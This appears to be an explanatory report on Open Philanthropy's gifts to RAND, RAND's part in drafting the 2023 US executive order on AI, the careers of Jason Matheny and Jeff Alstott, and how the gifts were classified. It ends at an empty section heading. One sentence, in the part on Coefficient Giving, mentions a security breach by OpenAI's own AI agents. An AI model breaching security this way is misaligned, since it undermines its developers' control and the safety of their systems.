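# Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND and RAND's part in the 2023 US executive order on AI

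## What are RAND, Open Philanthropy and the 2023 executive order?

In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $16 million for work on AI and other emerging technology. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that works largely for the US government. The same year, RAND staff helped the White House with Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. People disagree about how much of the order RAND wrote and whether a donor's money bought influence over federal rules. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND that it "apparently had an outsized role" in the drafting. By Cruz's account, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

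### RAND

RAND, short for "research and development", began in 1946 as a research project backed by the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948, according to its page of frequently asked questions. Its best-known early work concerned computing and nuclear deterrence. Later it also studied social policy. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, for example, measured how medical costs and people's health change when patients pay part of the bill. The organisation now calls itself RAND rather than the RAND Corporation, because "Corporation" makes people think of a business.

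RAND is legally a charity. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the form that American nonprofits file each year, lists it under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and reports that it employed 2,296 people during 2022. A 501(c)(3) organisation pays no income tax on its charitable work, but it must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, so it does not include advising the White House on an executive order.

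RAND's closest tie to the government is through the four federally funded research and development centres it runs. A federal department sponsors each one. According to RAND's overview, the centres produce only studies and analysis. They do not build weapons or manage programmes.

| Centre | Sponsor | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Project AIR FORCE | Air Force | Air and space power, threats, technology |
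| Arroyo Center | Army | Strategy, force design, training |
| National Defense Research Institute | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Defence strategy, intelligence, buying of weapons systems |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Department of Homeland Security | Terrorism, borders, disaster preparedness |

The Homeland Security centre is the newest. In October 2016, RAND announced that the department had chosen it to run the centre, with the University of Maryland and the University of Southern California among its partners (RAND, 2016). RAND's president, Jason Matheny, confirmed to a Senate committee in March 2023 that RAND had one centre for Homeland Security and three for the Department of Defense (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*).

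The White House sponsors none of the four. RAND has many more clients than sponsors, though. In a filing for a congressional hearing, RAND (2022) named about twenty federal bodies for which it had done research, from the Department of Agriculture to NASA. They included the Department of Commerce, which the order later required to collect the AI companies' reports.

Some kinds of funding leave RAND with more freedom than others. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the fiscal year that ended in September 2023 show total revenue of $501.7 million, including investment gains. Contracts and grants brought in $396.3 million, and federal agencies supplied 88 per cent of the American part of that. Contributions, which are gifts and firm promises of gifts, rose to $74.6 million from $14.8 million the year before.

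Under a contract, a client buys a study from RAND. The contract sets out the work, its stages and the date of the final report, and RAND earns the money as it does the work. A grant is less restrictive because the funder receives no product in exchange, but most conditional grants still pay for a specific piece of research, and the funder can keep or reclaim the money if RAND doesn't meet the conditions. A contribution has the fewest restrictions. RAND records the full amount when the donor gives or unconditionally promises it, and the donor may limit it to a particular purpose or let RAND decide how to use it.

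The most unusual figure in RAND's 2023 accounts appears to be unrestricted contributions, which rose to $32.4 million from $0.4 million a year earlier. That column also includes restricted gifts whose purpose RAND fulfilled within the year, so RAND could not spend all of the money as it chose. The income statement does not list donors, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from Open Philanthropy.

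RAND's clients and grantmakers largely set its research questions. Gifts are the exception, and RAND says it uses them to tackle questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for clients. Open Philanthropy's $16 million was about 3 per cent of RAND's revenue in fiscal 2023, but more than all the contributions RAND recorded in fiscal 2022. The comparison with contributions matters more, because gifts are the part of the budget that RAND's own leadership can direct. Contributions have since grown. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for fiscal 2025, the latest edition, put them at $96.7 million, while the federal share of American contracts and grants rose to 92 per cent.

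### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff looked for things worth funding and investigated them, and the couple's fortune paid for most of what the staff recommended.

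An early grant to RAND shows the process at small scale. In May 2014 Vermont passed a law that required a state official to report on the consequences of legalising marijuana, but the legislature set aside no money for the study. Beau Kilmer, a RAND researcher, thought a useful report would cost at least $123,000, and the state found $20,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, an existing grantee told Open Philanthropy's staff about the gap in June, conversations with Kilmer followed, and Good Ventures agreed in July to pay the remaining $103,000. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that RAND's rates seemed fairly high, that a cheaper researcher would have produced some report anyway, and that Vermont might never legalise the drug. Nine years before the AI grants, the same donors had thus paid RAND to do work that a government wanted but had not fully funded.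 Open Philanthropy published the sum, the reasoning and the names.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, picks causes before it picks grants. In an essay on its methods, Coefficient Giving (2025) lists three tests for a cause: importance (how many individuals the problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress extra money can buy). Within a cause, staff look for the most expected good per dollar. They can measure lead in spices, paint and blood when they work on lead poisoning, but they mostly lack such measurements for rare catastrophes. In those cases, for which the essay gives bioterrorism as an example, they fall back on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Grants to reduce catastrophic risk from AI have the same difficulty and depend heavily on the judgement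 of the people who recommend them.

Open Philanthropy funds work on AI risk because it believes competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, and that philanthropy can fill the gap. A company that makes its AI more capable collects the reward quickly and keeps it, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people. The foundation has funded AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and considers both governance and technical research worth funding. Its argument is standard in economics and a decent case for funding safety research, but it doesn't establish how close a private donor should get to the writing of public rules, which is the subject of the RAND dispute.

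The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes Moskovitz as a major investor in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic, which raised $124 million in early 2021. He still held the stake in 2023, when the money went to RAND and the White House drafted the order. In 2025 he moved it, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is wrong about who funds it. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. It is fair to ask about Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, but that investment does not make Open Philanthropy the company's foundation.

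Much of the criticism also concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape around 2010, largely among Oxford philosophers and charity researchers, and first focused on global poverty. Some members came to think that preventing even an unlikely catastrophe could do more good than almost anything else, because so many lives would be at stake, and advanced AI became their main concern. Critics inside and outside the movement say this reasoning gives speculative dangers too much weight relative to harms that people already suffer.

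Open Philanthropy's three tests are the effective altruism movement's usual way of comparing causes, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the things the foundation has funded, alongside global health, animal rights and AI safety. The foundation is still distinct from the movement. It has also backed trials of a malaria vaccine and campaigns to build more housing in American cities, and a RAND researcher on one of its grants need not share its philosophy. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that critics saw the attacks as a distraction from growing public worry about AI.

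Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had directed more than $4 billion, nearly all of it from one couple, and it wanted to advise other rich donors too. These donors gave over $100 million through it in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025. It still funds AI work. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes its $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate a security breach by OpenAI's own AI agents.

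### The executive order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to direct how departments use their existing powers, set them deadlines and tell them how to interpret a law. The president cannot use one to change a statute or spend money that Congress has not approved. Courts can strike down an order that lacks a basis in law, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 with Harry Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills.

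The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) reflects these limits. It opens by invoking the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws, and it directs agencies to act only as "consistent with applicable law". Its definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission. An order of this kind mostly binds officials, so a duty on private companies needs a basis in statute. Here the statute was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president call on industry for national defence. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports under that act, according to Lawfare's summary of section 4.2.

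The order ran to 36 pages and covered far more than large models. It set out eight principles: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The dispute over RAND centres on section 4, which covers safety and security, and especially on its reporting requirements. Two days after the signing, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reported that experts thought the order left practical questions open.

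Two RAND researchers, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, wrote in an April 2024 paper that the 2023 order "could be overturned by a new president", so Congress should consider something more permanent. Cruz later quoted the paper back to RAND. Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office and later issued AI orders of his own. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that his June 2026 order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes a further order on "super intelligence", issued in September together with an industry accord.

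The main dates up to the June 2026 order are these:

- **July 2022:** Jason Matheny, who had just left the Biden White House, becomes president of RAND.
- **8 March 2023:** Matheny suggests to a Senate committee that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI.
- **During 2023:** Open Philanthropy gives RAND $16 million for work on AI and emerging technology.
- **19 September 2023:** Jeff Alstott, who directs RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, testifies to a Senate subcommittee on threats from advanced technologies.
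- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **Mid-December 2023:** The news outlet Politico reports on RAND's part in the drafting and on the Open Philanthropy money.
- **13 September 2024:** Cruz asks RAND for documents and a detailed account of its role.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump rescinds the order.
- **18 November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **June 2026:** Trump's new order asks AI companies to let the government assess frontier models before release.

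## How did Jason Matheny come to lead RAND, and who joined him there?

Before Jason Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022, he ran a research agency for the US intelligence services, founded a Georgetown University think tank with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and led White House policy on technology and national security. Jeff Alstott, who built RAND's centre for technology and security, had worked in some of the same offices. Critics say these careers gave a donor a channel into government. Open Philanthropy had backed Matheny heavily before he joined RAND, but he had already held senior government posts by then.

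### From public health to intelligence research

Matheny started out in public health. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first weeks in the job, he was working on an HIV prevention programme in India when he learned that scientists had built the polio virus in a test tube. He began to read about the risks of biotechnology and kept coming across the name of Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Matheny emailed Marshall, unsure whether he had the right address. Marshall invited him to meet, which led Matheny into national security.

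A few years later he joined IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops new technology for the intelligence agencies. He first worked on detecting biological weapons. Later he ran the agency's Office of Anticipating Surprise and oversaw an experiment in which tens of thousands of ordinary people tried to predict world events. He became IARPA's director in 2015.

Matheny's work on AI policy also began in government. He co-chaired the task force that wrote the national AI research plan released by the White House in 2016, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. In 2018 he gained a seat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had just created. The Senate intelligence committee appointed him, as he later told the House intelligence committee in *RAND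 President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023).

### The Georgetown centre

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Matheny as founding director. The centre was to give the government nonpartisan analysis of new technologies and their effects on security, starting with AI. Georgetown described it as the largest American centre on AI and policy.

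Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, shows that the foundation was betting on Matheny in particular. Its staff had effectively done reference checks on him with people in defence, intelligence and policymaking. They considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. They also believed that he broadly shared their interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible, which is close to a definition of effective altruism. They listed his possible departure among the grant's risks and wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left.

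Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021. Five months later Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET, so by then its support did not depend on Matheny being in charge. Including an $8 million grant from January 2021, the three awards total about $102 million. The Washington Examiner puts the total for 2019 to 2021 at $97 million and reports that Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding.

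One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare staff, students and others for "key roles within the policy community", so a critic can fairly say that Open Philanthropy knew it was helping to train future officials. It's harder to argue that the foundation set out in 2019 to get AI regulated, because it worried that heavy government involvement, and regulation especially, could be premature and harmful. It listed the chance that CSET might attract such attention too early as a risk of the grant. It wanted policymakers to hear more about accidents and arms races, and less about technological superiority for its own sake.

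Matheny's director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy. He also hired William Hannas, who had been the lead China analyst for science and technology in a branch of the CIA, and Jamie Baker, who had been chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown teacher who studied cybersecurity and statecraft, joined as a faculty fellow and later followed Matheny into the White House.

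### Why RAND chose Matheny

RAND needed a new president because Michael Rich was retiring. Rich had started there as a summer intern in 1975 and had led it since 2011. Annual revenue grew from $250 million to more than $350 million under his leadership, according to MyNewsLA, a local news site. He announced he would leave the following year, once RAND had found a successor.

RAND (2022) announced on 7 June that Matheny would become its sixth president on 5 July. The search committee had considered nearly 200 people (more than 200, according to RAND's later profile). Michael Leiter, the board's chair and a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center, said Matheny stood out for his vision, intellectual leadership, research experience and innovative mindset. Leiter also said he had been a heavy reader of RAND's work while in senior government jobs.

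Most organisations say this kind of thing about a new chief executive. RAND probably had a more practical reason for choosing Matheny, although it didn't give it. Most of RAND's research income comes from federal agencies, and Matheny had both produced and used research inside the government.

The committee also asked staff, clients, grantmakers and donors what sort of leader RAND needed. Leiter did not name the donors, so his statement doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy was consulted, and it gives no reason to think that the foundation picked the president.

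Matheny arrived with firm views about catastrophic risk. The RAND profile lists his priorities as making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts in public life. He pointed out that making a virus from scratch cost about $100,000, while developing a vaccine cost more than $1 billion. When asked, he said he would like future histories to remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater".

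That was in August 2022, the year before Open Philanthropy's $16 million in gifts, so the gifts can't have caused these concerns, though they could pay for more work on them. Matheny is still RAND's president and chief executive, and is also a trustee, according to its *Leadership* page, which has lists from April and July 2026.

### Jeff Alstott and RAND's technology centre

Alstott is a scientist by training, with a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks. At IARPA he managed research on AI, biosecurity and forecasting, and helped lead working groups on gathering intelligence about AI, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a biography for a conference on AI in Singapore. He then worked at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Matheny also held posts at both, and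 a biography from ARLIS, an intelligence and security laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists his titles. By September 2023 Alstott was a senior information scientist at RAND, according to his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023).

| Employer | Matheny | Alstott |
|---|---|---|
| IARPA | Director from 2015 | Programme manager |
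| National Security Council | Coordinator for technology and national security | Director for technology and national security |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Deputy director for national security | Assistant director for technology competition and risks |
| RAND | President from July 2022 | Founding director, Center for Technology and Security Policy |

The biographies don't date Alstott's government jobs, so they do not prove that he reported to Matheny or that the two overlapped everywhere they both worked. Still, their titles at the National Security Council are nearly the same, and they very likely knew each other well before RAND. None of these jobs was at an organisation that Open Philanthropy had founded or mainly funded. Alstott's expertise, like most of Matheny's, came from working in government.

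In *RAND's Jeff Alstott on Facts and Policymaking*, an interview with the technology policy podcast ChinaTalk, Alstott said he had come to RAND nearly three years earlier to build a lasting group of researchers on frontier AI and national security. The centre had grown to between 50 and 100 people, depending on how one counts. He summed up its mission as "beat China and don't die".

It tried to predict what officials would ask in six months or six years and have the answer ready. For example, in a project on electricity for AI, Alstott paired energy researchers with specialists in AI computing. He asked them to list every step the executive branch could take and to estimate how many gigawatts each would add to the grid. The work took about a year, and the team briefed policymakers on the results.

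The value of such work depends on it reaching officials at the right moment, and someone who has worked in the White House will know better than most what they need and when. This knowledge worries critics because it gives a research group unusually good access. Government experience is also quite common at RAND, whose trustees in 2026 included Chuck Hagel, a former defence secretary, Janet Napolitano, a former homeland security secretary, and Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser.

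Alstott told ChinaTalk that he would step down as director within a few months. The staff page for RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology now lists Steph Guerra as director and does not include Alstott among the centre's leaders.

### Ben Buchanan and the personnel documents

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on documents about Matheny's time in the White House, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While there, Matheny hired Buchanan, by then director of CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI, to help the administration shape its AI policies. Buchanan stayed on Georgetown's payroll, and the federal government reimbursed the university for his salary and benefits at the end of each month.

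Matheny did this under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets outside organisations lend staff to federal agencies. The rules appear in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. Universities, state, local and tribal governments, and federally funded research centres can take part, including the kind of centre RAND runs for the Pentagon and Homeland Security.

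An assignment requires a written agreement between the agency and the employer, but not OPM's approval. The worker must agree to it and must have held a career job with the employer for at least 90 days. The assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. Some workers receive a temporary federal appointment. Others go on "detail", which means they remain employees of the lending organisation for most purposes, as Buchanan's pay arrangement suggests he did. An assignee can lead a project but can't appraise or discipline staff, and the assignment must end at once if the worker leaves the original employer.

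The two sides negotiate whether the agency covers all, some or none of the cost, and OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share. In Buchanan's case, the government ultimately paid. Open Philanthropy had funded nearly all of CSET, but based on the facts the Washington Examiner reported, it did not pay for Buchanan's work in the White House.

The Examiner calls the act little known. Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) say legal scholars had paid it little attention, and describe loans under the act as a way for agencies to cope with a shortage of experts, including in AI. OPM thinks agencies use the act too little. Matheny still favoured temporary hiring after he moved to RAND. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), his April 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he advised the Defense Department to recruit AI experts from the private sector for short-term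 or part-time posts.

Ted Cruz objected to the practice in letters to federal agencies in 2024. According to the Washington Examiner, he argued that AI fellows who entered government this way might shape policy for their organisations' funders, and that large technology companies were using the fellows to influence the administration "from the inside". He named Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration.

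Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said that he had taken leave from his professorship to do the job, and that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts.

Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to people on loan. According to OPM's summary, they may not take part in a matter in which they, their immediate family, a partner or the organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. A Georgetown employee, for example, could not handle a matter in which Georgetown had money at stake. The summary does not mention the employer's donors, or companies in which those donors have invested. Buchanan could therefore have followed the rules without answering Cruz's complaint, which is about a more distant connection than the rules cover.

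As evidence of influence, the Washington Examiner notes that Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep them. But a company's letter supporting an existing policy is weak evidence that the company was behind it, and people worried about China's military had their own reasons to want the limits. The article reports no instruction from Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz to Matheny or Buchanan, and it accepts that their ties to CSET do not mean that donors dictated their views.

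It also makes the more persuasive point that donors often choose people who already agree with them, and some observers think this gives the preferences of the wealthy more weight in policy debates. This can happen without anyone giving orders. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that Matheny's outlook was part of his appeal, and then paid to set up the centre from which he later recruited Buchanan. Matheny might well have reached the White House anyway, given his record at IARPA and his seat on the AI commission, but it is less clear whether he would have had a ready-made team of AI policy specialists to hire from.

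## How much did Open Philanthropy give RAND, and on what terms?

Between April 2023 and May 2025, Open Philanthropy made six gifts to RAND, totaling $32 million, for work on AI and emerging technology. Of that, $16 million came in 2023, the year of the executive order. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend all six gifts as he chose. Open Philanthropy gave another $10 million in September 2025 for a named project. It also made a biosecurity gift in May 2023, about as large as that year's two AI gifts combined.

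### The gifts for AI

| Date | Sum | Use | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; graduate school; China research centre; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | — |
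| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Trevor Levin |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training programme; graduate school; China research centre; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities | Trevor Levin |

Muehlhauser led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, and Levin worked on its AI governance and policy team. The September 2025 gift brings the total to $42 million. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, lists that gift in its entry *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

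Open Philanthropy had earlier given RAND a $30,751 planning grant for exploratory work by one researcher, Andrew Lohn, on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that an AI system can be trusted to work as intended. The April 2023 gift was nearly 180 times as large.

The obvious change in between was that Matheny had become president, nine months before the April gift. Open Philanthropy explained its reason: "We have been impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security". It cited his time at IARPA, at the Georgetown centre and in the White House, and added that RAND was well placed to use the money. It repeated this explanation almost word for word for the April 2024 gift. Open Philanthropy had itself paid to set up the Georgetown centre, so it was partly judging the results of its own earlier funding.

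Open Philanthropy seems to have been backing Matheny more than a research plan. RAND would probably have received much less money, or none, if the foundation hadn't known its president. That supports the critics' view that the personal connection mattered, but it doesn't show what Open Philanthropy expected Matheny to do about any particular regulation.

After the April gift, RAND publicly thanked Open Philanthropy as one of five foundations that had contributed $5 million or more. The thanks appeared in an 18 May 2023 announcement about a fundraising campaign that had raised $311 million since March 2020 (RAND 2023).

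### The biosecurity gift and the competing totals

The biosecurity gift is the main reason people quote different totals for 2023. *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, dates the gift to May 2023 and lists it as $16.5 million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, recommended it. Matheny again had discretion over the money and assigned it to research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and to training people for the field.

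In May 2024, Open Philanthropy still listed the same gift at $14 million. The foundation seems to have added $2.5 million later and kept the original date.

Tax filings provide a partial check. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from American nonprofits' returns, lists four payments from Good Ventures to RAND for 2023: $10.5 million, $10 million, $5.5 million and $666,667. Two match the AI gifts exactly. The $10 million was probably a first instalment of the biosecurity gift, although the filings label every payment "general support". For 2024, the profile lists two payments of $2.5 million. One matches the AI gift of April 2024, and the other could be the addition to the biosecurity gift.

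| What one counts | Total for 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI gifts only | $16 million |
| Payments in Good Ventures' tax filings | $26.7 million |
| AI and biosecurity gifts, at the $14 million figure | $30 million |
| AI and biosecurity gifts, at the $16.5 million figure | $32.5 million |

Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND "more than $15 million this year", according to the report's summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden’s AI* (2023). That total fits the AI gifts alone, so a figure of $30 million or more for 2023 doesn't necessarily mean that money was hidden. The $32.5 million given for all purposes in 2023 is also easy to confuse with the $32 million given for AI between 2023 and May 2025, but they are different sets of gifts.

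The $16 million is more relevant to the dispute over the reporting requirements, because those rules concerned large AI models. But the biosecurity gift is somewhat relevant too, because the order also dealt with the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons. It makes sense to count both when asking how much RAND relied on one donor.

### What "discretionary" means

With a discretionary gift, RAND's president decides which projects receive the money. Open Philanthropy chose how much to give, when, and whether to give again. It filed these gifts under risks from advanced AI, so both sides had that subject in mind. Its descriptions of the gifts include no reporting requirement, deadline or right to approve the results.

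A government research contract, by contrast, commits RAND to a specific study. On federal contracts, the government also negotiates the rates at which it covers RAND's overheads, and defence auditors check the costs RAND bills, according to RAND's 2023 accounts.

Open Philanthropy had earlier funded RAND on tighter terms. Its $103,000 grant in 2014 for the marijuana study in Vermont paid for a single report, which RAND had to finish by 15 January 2015, a date set by state law. Open Philanthropy explained at the time that the law also listed topics to cover, such as savings or costs to the state. RAND would have broken the agreement if it had spent the money on a different study. Matheny could presumably have moved money from the 2023 training programme to the research fund without breaking any agreement.

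These terms are reasonable evidence against the accusation that Open Philanthropy bought a particular policy proposal. A donor that wants a specific result would normally ask for it, and RAND had no stated obligation to produce one. The terms are weaker evidence against influence in general, since RAND's president knew that more money might follow. That knowledge alone doesn't show whether RAND's findings were affected.

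It's also not entirely clear how RAND classified the money. In fiscal 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024, RAND recorded only $3.8 million in contributions without donor restrictions. But Open Philanthropy made AI gifts of $13.5 million between April and August 2024 alone, all supposedly to be spent at Matheny's discretion. RAND must have recorded most of that elsewhere, probably as restricted gifts.

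There are innocent explanations. RAND treats a promised payment as restricted until it falls due, even if the donor sets no limits on how RAND spends it. RAND also later found that it had misclassified some contributions as restricted to a purpose, and it corrected its 2024 figures. RAND's *How We're Funded*, which covers fiscal 2025, lists money recommended by Coefficient Giving under unrestricted gifts. That money reached RAND through the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that holds donors' money and pays it out on their advice.

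The two gifts Levin recommended were more specific in practice. Matheny formally had discretion over the $6 million from August 2024, but Open Philanthropy recorded that he had allocated it to the Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* also lists it under the centre's name. The description of the $10 million gift from September 2025 doesn't mention his discretion. The gift supports RAND's work on Canary, which makes it much more like an ordinary project grant.

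### What the money paid for

Matheny used the April 2023 gift to start the technology policy training programme and the research fund. The training programme appears to have offered fellowships, since the April 2024 gift was titled "Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research". The fund was meant to produce information that policymakers needed about emerging technology and security.

Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* adds two uses for the October 2023 gift: a new research centre on China and support for the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the same four uses for the May 2025 gift in the same words, still calling the China centre "new", so the list seems to be a standing description. It doesn't show how much money went to each use, such as the China centre or fellows.

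In 2023, RAND's graduate school awarded doctorates in policy analysis. It is now called the RAND School of Public Policy and, according to RAND's 2025 accounts, also offers master's degrees in national security policy and technology policy analysis. Open Philanthropy's support may have helped with this expansion, but the school had other large donors, and RAND does not attribute the new degrees to any one donor in those accounts.

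#### The Technology and Security Policy Center

This centre matters most to the dispute because Jeff Alstott, its founding director, had worked in the White House. SCAI's biography of Alstott describes the centre's work as policy research and development on "technology competition and risks". RAND told applicants in a job advertisement, *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, that the White House, government departments and the British and EU governments had used the centre's research. It also said that former staff had taken important roles at the National Security Council and the Department of Commerce, which the order put in charge of the companies' reports.

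The foundation's records show that the 2023 gifts were for RAND's technology policy work generally, and RAND's president could have passed some of the money to Alstott's team. Critics often treat the gifts as money for this centre. That is plausible, since the research fund covered the same subjects, but the records do not establish it. They first list the centre as a recipient in August 2024, ten months after Biden signed the order.

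Alstott's centre later became part of RAND's present Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which also builds on the work of the Meselson Center, which worked on biosecurity. According to RAND, CAST studies the electricity and computing power that AI needs, the security of AI systems, and how AI could help someone make a pathogen. It also works on "mirror life", a possible form of life made from mirror-image molecules that might endanger people, animals and plants. RAND is developing AI analysts to do some of CAST's research.

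In a later job advertisement, RAND named Sella Nevo as CAST's founding director and described two AI security teams with at least 15 researchers between them. CAST is part of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. Matan Chorev became head of the division in March 2026, a year after joining as deputy director (RAND 2026). Because AI and biosecurity now share a centre, it has become harder to separate the foundation's AI funding from its biosecurity funding.

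Donors, including Open Philanthropy, support much of CAST's research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also gave about $1 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

#### Canary

Canary is a joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. According to RAND's *Canary*, the two organisations develop ways to evaluate new systems before companies release them, and share the results. RAND mainly contributes policy research, and METR its experience testing how AI systems behave when they act on their own.

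Most of the money that RAND and METR have announced for Canary came through the Audacious Project, a funding collaboration housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put the total at about $38 million, of which METR was to receive roughly $17 million and RAND, presumably, the remaining $21 million or so. Open Philanthropy's $10 million may overlap with this $21 million or be additional to it.

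### The share of RAND's budget

The $16 million for AI equals 3.2 per cent of RAND's $501.7 million revenue in fiscal 2023 and 21 per cent of that year's $74.6 million in contributions.

The dates don't quite line up, though. RAND's fiscal year ends on 30 September, and Open Philanthropy dates the $10.5 million gift to October 2023. Unless the foundation had already promised the money, it belongs in the next year's accounts. It's safer to take fiscal 2023 and 2024 together:

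| Open Philanthropy gifts, October 2022 to September 2024 | Sum | Share of RAND's revenue ($1,012.4 million) | Share of RAND's contributions ($107.3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | $29.5 million | 2.9% | 27% |
| AI and biosecurity | $46 million | 4.5% | 43% |

The last column assumes that RAND recorded all this money as contributions. RAND counts some foundation money as grants instead, and if it did so here, the true share would be lower. Even so, Open Philanthropy was clearly a minor source of RAND's total income and a very large source of its gifts, so each side in the dispute can cite an accurate percentage that supports its case.

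Gifts matter more to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division than elsewhere in the organisation, where federal agencies provide most of the funding. The balance that donors had restricted to the division grew from $1.2 million in September 2023 to $8.6 million a year later and $18.6 million by September 2025. These balances don't include unrestricted money that RAND's leaders assigned to the division.

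RAND as a whole has also come to depend more on philanthropy. In fiscal 2025 it received $59.2 million in contributions and $32.2 million from foundations, together 19 per cent of its income after subtracting subcontracts and research it had initiated itself. The contributions alone slightly exceeded what the Department of Homeland Security paid. One unnamed donor accounted for about 68 per cent of the $51.3 million in pledges still unpaid in September 2025. That donor was probably not Open Philanthropy, whose known gifts from that year were far smaller than the roughly $35 million pledged.

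### How the gifts line up with the order

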